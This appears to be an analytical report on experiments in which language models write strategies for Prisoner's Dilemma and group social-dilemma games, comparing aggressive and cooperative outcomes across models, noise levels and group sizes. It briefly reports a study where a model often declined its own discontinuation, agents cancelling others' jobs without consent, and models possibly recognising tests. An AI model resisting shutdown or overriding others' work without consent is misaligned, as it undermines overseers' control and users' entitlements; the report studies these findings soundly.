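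Yet aggressive takeovers became more common in 11 of 12 comparisons. The calculated columns below apply the general formula to the noisy payoffs.

| Strategies | Four aggressive players: no noise | with noise | calculated with noise | Eight aggressive players: no noise | with noise | calculated with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, Default | 14% | 16% | 20% | 66% | 59% | 52% |
| ChatGPT-4o, Refine | 19% | 28% | 26% | 49% | 63% | 59% |
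| ChatGPT-4o, Prose | 13% | 23% | 26% | 35% | 60% | 59% |
| Claude, Default | 4% | 15% | 14% | 36% | 41% | 48% |
| Claude, Refine | 16% | 37% | 30% | 50% | 60% | 64% |
| Claude, Prose | 14% | 17% | 31% | 41% | 61% | 65% |

Several of the individual changes could be due to chance, but the overall increase could not. In balanced populations, aggressive strategies won 136 of 600 runs with noise and 80 without. In tilted populations, they won 344 with noise and 277 without.

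Willis and colleagues suggest that noise hides exploitation. An opponent's sudden defection after a run of cooperation must be deliberate when there is no noise, but with noise it may be an accident. The case for retaliating is then weaker, so a player can get away with occasional deliberate defections.

A simpler explanation is that noise made all players' scores more alike. This is an inference from the payoffs and does not appear in the paper. When payoffs differ less, chance has more influence on which players take over, and the results move towards the starting shares. Without noise, aggression was well below its starting share in 11 of the 12 conditions, so this shift alone would make it look more successful. It would also explain why aggression declined only with ChatGPT-4o's Default strategies from the tilted start, where it was already at its starting share without noise.

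Both explanations can be true, since hidden exploitation would also narrow the payoff gap. But hidden exploitation should let aggressive players beat their opponents by more, and the only clear increase was in ChatGPT-4o's Prose strategies, where the aggressive players' lead over cooperative opponents grew from 0.21 to 0.44 points a round. The lead shrank in ChatGPT-4o's Default strategies and showed no consistent change in Claude's.

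With the Default and Refine prompts, the gap narrowed mainly because cooperation earned fewer points. In a balanced population, Claude's cooperative and neutral Default players fell from about 2.42 points a round to 1.90, while its aggressive players rose only from 1.47 to 1.51. With Prose, aggressive players gained. Claude's gained most against each other, rising from 1.64 to 2.19, perhaps because an accidental cooperative move sometimes broke a run of mutual defection. The gain in those matches could not have come from secretly exploiting cooperators, since both players were aggressive.

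Across the 1,200 noisy runs, the formula predicts about 494 aggressive takeovers, and the simulations produced 480. The only large error is for Claude's Prose strategies in balanced populations, where aggression won 17% of runs instead of the predicted 31%. That error is evidence against the idea that noise gave aggression some further advantage.

### How often aggression beat its starting share

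Aggressive strategies took over more often than their starting share would predict in only one of the 24 combinations of model, prompt, starting population and noise. This happened with Claude's Refine strategies, with noise and a balanced start, where they took over in 37% of runs against a benchmark of 33%. A result at least that high would occur about a quarter of the time if payoffs made no difference. Across all combinations, aggressive strategies took over in 837 of the 2,400 runs, compared with an expected 1,200.

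The same results do support the word "persist". In eight of the 24 conditions, seven of them noisy, aggression was so close to its starting share that 100 runs are too few to show a disadvantage. "Dominate" is accurate for six conditions if it means that most runs ended in an aggressive equilibrium. All six started with eight aggressive players. Zúñiga Bolívar tested newer models in *Not a Monolith*, and with noise and a mostly aggressive start, aggression exceeded its starting share in half of the twelve cases.

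The loss from an aggressive takeover also varies. With ChatGPT-4o's Default strategies and no noise, an all-aggressive population earns 1.81 points a round, while an all-cooperative one earns 3.00. In the single condition where aggression beat its benchmark, the gap is much smaller, 1.95 against 2.05, because noise had already removed most of the benefit of cooperation.

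## What tests of newer models and larger groups found

Zúñiga Bolívar repeated the experiment twice in 2026, with eight newer models in all. Without noise, aggressive strategies were again at a disadvantage. With noise, they did better than in 2025, and for some models they had a clear advantage. Willis and colleagues extended their method from pairs of players to groups. In groups of 64, selfish instructions usually won.

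### The same experiment with eight newer models

The May study covered Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini. The August study, *Not a Monolith*, covered four models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1. Both studies used the same prompt styles, tournament and starting populations as the 2025 study, but ran each condition 500 times instead of 100. With that many runs, chance alone would rarely move a result more than about 4 percentage points from the starting share.

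This table gives the percentage of runs without noise in which aggressive players took over:

| Model | Four aggressive players: Default | Refine | Prose | Eight aggressive players: Default | Refine | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 23 | 5 | 12 | 59 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 21 | 24 | 24 | 56 | 65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 27 | 19 | 36 | 62 | 60 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 | 4 | 12 | 22 | 28 | 46 |
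| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 | 16 | 13 | 37 | 44 | 48 |
| Qwen3-Max | 1 | 12 | 14 | 19 | 43 | 36 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 13 | 18 | 17 | 38 | 57 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8 | 23 | 21 | 45 | 55 | 70 |

Aggressive strategies finished clearly below their starting share of 33% in all 24 balanced populations. They won 12.9% of these runs on average in May and 12.5% in August, almost the same as the 13.3% in 2025. From the tilted start, where they made up 67% of the population, they finished well below that share in 21 cases and close to it in the other three.

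Zúñiga Bolívar measures cooperative bias differently, by counting the combinations of model and prompt in which cooperative players took over balanced populations more often than players with either of the other attitudes. The count fell from 10 of 12 in May to 6 of 12 in August. This drop means little, because neutral strategies cooperated nearly as much as cooperative ones, so the count mostly depends on which of the two finished slightly ahead. With Kimi's Default strategies, for example, cooperative and neutral players each took over in 49% of the runs. When a second model re-coded 8 of every 75 strategies, the August count rose from 6 to 9.

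In the May study, each company's model turned its own strategies into code, so poor programming would have made a model's good strategies look bad. In August, Zúñiga Bolívar had GPT-5.4 Mini code all the strategies, and used the re-coding to check whether the choice of that model affected the results. The 2025 study also used a single model to write the code, so the problem affects only the May comparison between companies.

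With one converter, aggressive takeovers under the Default prompt still ranged from 1% for Qwen to 9% for DeepSeek. Chance in the simulations can't explain a difference this large, and it remained after the re-coding. The four companies' models evidently wrote different strategies, although re-coding all 75 strategies might have changed more than re-coding 8 did.

Nobody appears to have published results of this experiment with the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) reports the closest test. It offered GPT Sol 5.6, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 choices that affected both the model and another agent. One offer gave the other agent 10,000 extra credits if the model accepted its own discontinuation. GPT Sol 5.6 accepted less than half the time in most conditions. It accepted often in a condition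 labelled "continuation", and when the other agent had different weights (the numbers that training sets) but similar capabilities. How often it accepted depended on who the other agent was, which is information unavailable to strategies in the 2025 experiment.

### Prompts that helped aggression

Without noise, ChatGPT-4o's Default strategies had the highest rate of aggressive takeovers in the 2025 study, at 66% of runs from the tilted start. Newer models' Default strategies averaged 27% from the same start, and the highest rate among them was 45%.

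Prose strategies, which begin from a real-world scenario, averaged 52%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek and GLM, aggressive Prose strategies earned 0.14 to 0.37 points more per round than cooperative ones when facing an aggressive opponent. This advantage helps an aggressive majority sustain itself, and in the 2025 study only Default strategies had it. The change matters because people will usually describe a situation to an assistant in ordinary language, without mentioning game theory.

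Refine, the prompt that adds self-criticism, again narrowed the payoff gap between aggressive and cooperative strategies. Zúñiga Bolívar divides the average payoff of aggressive strategies by that of cooperative ones, so a ratio of 1 means equal payoffs. Refine raised this ratio in all eight models, with the smallest rise in DeepSeek (0.73 to 0.80) and the largest in Qwen (0.43 to 0.82). With Refine, aggressive strategies also took over balanced populations more often in all eight models.

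The reasons differed greatly between models. When one of Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies met a cooperative one, both earned about 1.89 points a round under Default. Under Refine the aggressive player earned 2.82 and the cooperative one 2.77, so the two were cooperating most of the time, even though one was meant to be aggressive. Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive strategies instead became much better at exploiting cooperative opponents. Their score rose from 1.24 points to 2.29, while their opponents' rose only from 1.24 to 1.47. The ratio alone doesn't show this difference, since it rose by about 0.3 for both models.

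### Whether noise gives aggression a real advantage

The 2025 results left open whether noise helps aggression or only makes everyone's scores more alike, which would move takeover rates towards the starting shares. The newer models provide a test, because the second explanation cannot push aggression past its starting share. These are the percentages of aggressive takeovers with noise:

| Model | Four aggressive players: Default | Refine | Prose | Eight aggressive players: Default | Refine | Prose |
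|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24 | 29 | 28 | 60 | 62 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20 | 36 | 40 | 61 | 73 | 77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31 | 32 | 36 | 63 | 66 | 70 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 14 | 25 | 31 | 52 | 60 | 66 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 42 | 38 | 40 | 75 | 74 | 72 |
| Qwen3-Max | 44 | 29 | 31 | 77 | 58 | 67 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 28 | 25 | 31 | 59 | 55 | 63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 35 | 35 | 41 | 72 | 66 | 80 |

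Most of these results are near the starting shares of 33% and 67%, as they should be if noise mainly evens out the scores. But 14 of the 48, including all six of DeepSeek's, are higher than chance can plausibly explain, when we would expect about one. In particular, aggression won 70% of the tilted runs of GLM's Prose strategies without noise and 80% with noise, although a move towards the starting share would have lowered the figure slightly.

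Qwen's Default strategies changed most, from 1% to 44% in balanced populations. Without noise, the aggressive strategies never cooperated, and the cooperative ones cooperated with them about once in 1,000 rounds, so their matches were almost identical to those between a player who always defects and a Tit-for-Tat player. For those two strategies, the general takeover formula from the previous section gives defectors a 1% chance from four players and a 20% chance from eight, compared with 1% and 19% in the simulations.

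With a 10% chance that a move is flipped, the same calculation gives a constant defector an average of 1.60 points a round against Tit-for-Tat and 1.29 against another defector. Tit-for-Tat averages 1.20 against the defector and 2.25 against another Tit-for-Tat player. The formula then gives defectors 17% from four players and 54% from eight, well below the 44% and 77% in the simulations, so noise acting on simple reciprocators explains only part of the rise.

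The rest probably comes from the strategies, because the models wrote separate ones for the noisy games. Qwen's cooperative strategies may have forgiven too much, or lost more cooperation to accidents than Tit-for-Tat does. Its aggressive ones may have defected selectively, which would fit Willis and colleagues' suggestion that noise hides exploitation. The published payoffs cover only the games without noise, so they don't show which of these happened. Aggression can have a real advantage in noisy games, but this depends on the model. Kimi's and GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies never finished above their starting share by more than chance could explain.

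### From pairs to groups

In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who retaliates always punishes the one who defected. In their 2026 follow-up, Willis and colleagues studied three games in which it is much harder to target the defector.

In the public goods game, each player keeps a point or contributes it, and the game doubles the contributions and shares them equally among everyone. In the collective risk dilemma, all players receive 2 points if at least half of them contribute, and those who don't contribute keep an extra point. In the common pool game, players harvest a stock that regrows. If everyone shows restraint, the group takes half the stock and it recovers fully by the next round. If everyone harvests heavily, nothing is left after the first round.

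The later version of the paper used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Prompts asked for either a collective or a selfish strategy, with synonyms such as "prosocial" and "opportunistic". In the simulations, users tended to copy the model and instruction of people who earned more. The table covers runs in which each user played 16 games before comparing results with others. It shows how many users had collective instructions at the end, and how much of the gap between the worst and best possible group outcomes the group closed.

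| Game | Groups of 4: collective users | Welfare captured | Groups of 64: collective users | Welfare captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 63% | 10% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 19% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 54% | 90% | 20% | 14% |

With four games instead of 16, the results for groups of 64 were nearly the same. Collective users made up 9–19% of the group, and the groups reached 4–23% of the achievable welfare.

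Reciprocity failed in large groups partly because players learned after each round how many others had cooperated, but not which ones. A player who stops contributing in response to a free-rider therefore also punishes the contributors, who may then stop too.

The punishment is also weaker in larger groups. With doubled contributions, withholding one point lowers every other player's payoff by 0.5 points in a group of 4, but by only 0.03 in a group of 64. Larger groups also reduce the incentive to set a good example. In a group of 4, a player who contributes one point gets half of it back and loses 0.5 points, so it breaks even if its example persuades one other player to contribute. In a group of 64, it would have to persuade 31 others.

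Small groups also help cooperation because some of them, by chance, contain only users with collective instructions. If half of all users have such instructions, this happens in about one in 16 groups of four, but almost never in a group of 64. These all-collective groups do very well, and other users copy them. Willis and colleagues use this effect, known as group selection, to explain why collective instructions did best in small common pool groups.

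Changing how strongly users responded to differences in earnings did not reverse the result for large groups. In groups of 64, 23–36% of users ended up with collective instructions when imitation was weak, compared with only 3–6% when it was strong.

However, selfish instructions sometimes led to good outcomes. In small common pool groups with strong imitation, only 12% of users had collective instructions at the end, yet the groups achieved 94% of the possible welfare. Most users had switched to Gemini's selfish strategies, which often opened by cooperating. A competent selfish strategy preserves the stock for its own future harvests, provided the group is small enough for one user's restraint to make a difference.

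Willis and colleagues emphasized a different finding in the first version of the paper, from February 2026. They reported that more recent models tended to produce worse outcomes than older ones when agents put individual gain first. They compared Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini with DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B. In public goods groups where every prompt asked for exploitation, Claude's strategies earned the lowest possible payoff, while DeepSeek's still did well.

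Some of the older models may have looked better because they followed the instruction less closely. Mistral's exploitative strategies hardly differed from its collective ones. Llama and Mistral also failed to turn some of their strategies into working code, so the strategies that remained were probably the simpler ones. The later version omits all three older models and drops the claim.

The effect of group size is better supported, because it appears in both versions despite the change of models. In the February version, groups of 4 captured 20–73% of the achievable welfare and groups of 64 captured 5–20%. The effect could also reconcile these results with the persistent cooperative advantage that Zúñiga Bolívar found, a conflict that the May study does not resolve. Newer models can write good reciprocal strategies for pairs and still do badly in games where reciprocity has little effect.

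### What carries over to agents in use

Willis and colleagues recommend that users inspect and test a written strategy before they deploy it. In the February follow-up, for example, anyone reading the code could have spotted a mistake in some of GPT-5 Mini's strategies for the collective risk dilemma. These strategies assumed a rota, with even-numbered players cooperating in even-numbered rounds, although the prompt had ruled out such arrangements. They then punished other players for breaking the rota, even though those players had no information about it.

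Inspection is less useful when each strategy is sensible for its own user but the combination causes harm. For these cases, Willis and colleagues suggest mechanisms that sustain cooperation, such as reputation and communication. Reputation would let players respond to individual free-riders, and communication would let them agree on a rota. Developers could also bias their models towards collective welfare, they suggest. Users would lose some individual advantage, and a company that did this alone might lose customers to one that didn't.

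More Prisoner's Dilemma experiments may not show how deployed agents will behave. The game is famous, so it appears in models' training data, and models may repeat textbook advice that they would not apply to an unfamiliar dispute. Small changes in framing can reverse their choices, as happened when Pal and colleagues added one sentence about maximising points. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. If a model cooperates because it is a poor strategist, a more capable successor may not cooperate.

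Researchers could instead measure narrower traits, such as whether an agent keeps commitments that are against its interest or can judge who is trustworthy, and then use simulations to check whether those traits predict how groups fare. The doubts apply more to forecasts about particular models than to the finding that anonymity and larger groups weaken reciprocity, which follows largely from the payoffs.

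*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested agents in more realistic work. It compared a single agent serving several users with a team in which each user had a separate agent. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible value, while teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they could not.

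Inaction was a bigger problem than aggression. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents canceled or shrank others' jobs without consent around four to seven times per run, but runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. Teams needed to cut less valuable jobs, and those that didn't interfere often left them running. The iterated Prisoner's Dilemma can't be used to detect a failure to act because every player must move in every round.

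Communication did not always help. In a simulated clinic where agents could already read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams met 81% of urgent requests without direct messages and 70% with them. When agents placed group orders and bookings, they often committed before reading messages from the others. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then honoured the user's request in 73% of cases, compared with 46% in reruns without the rule.
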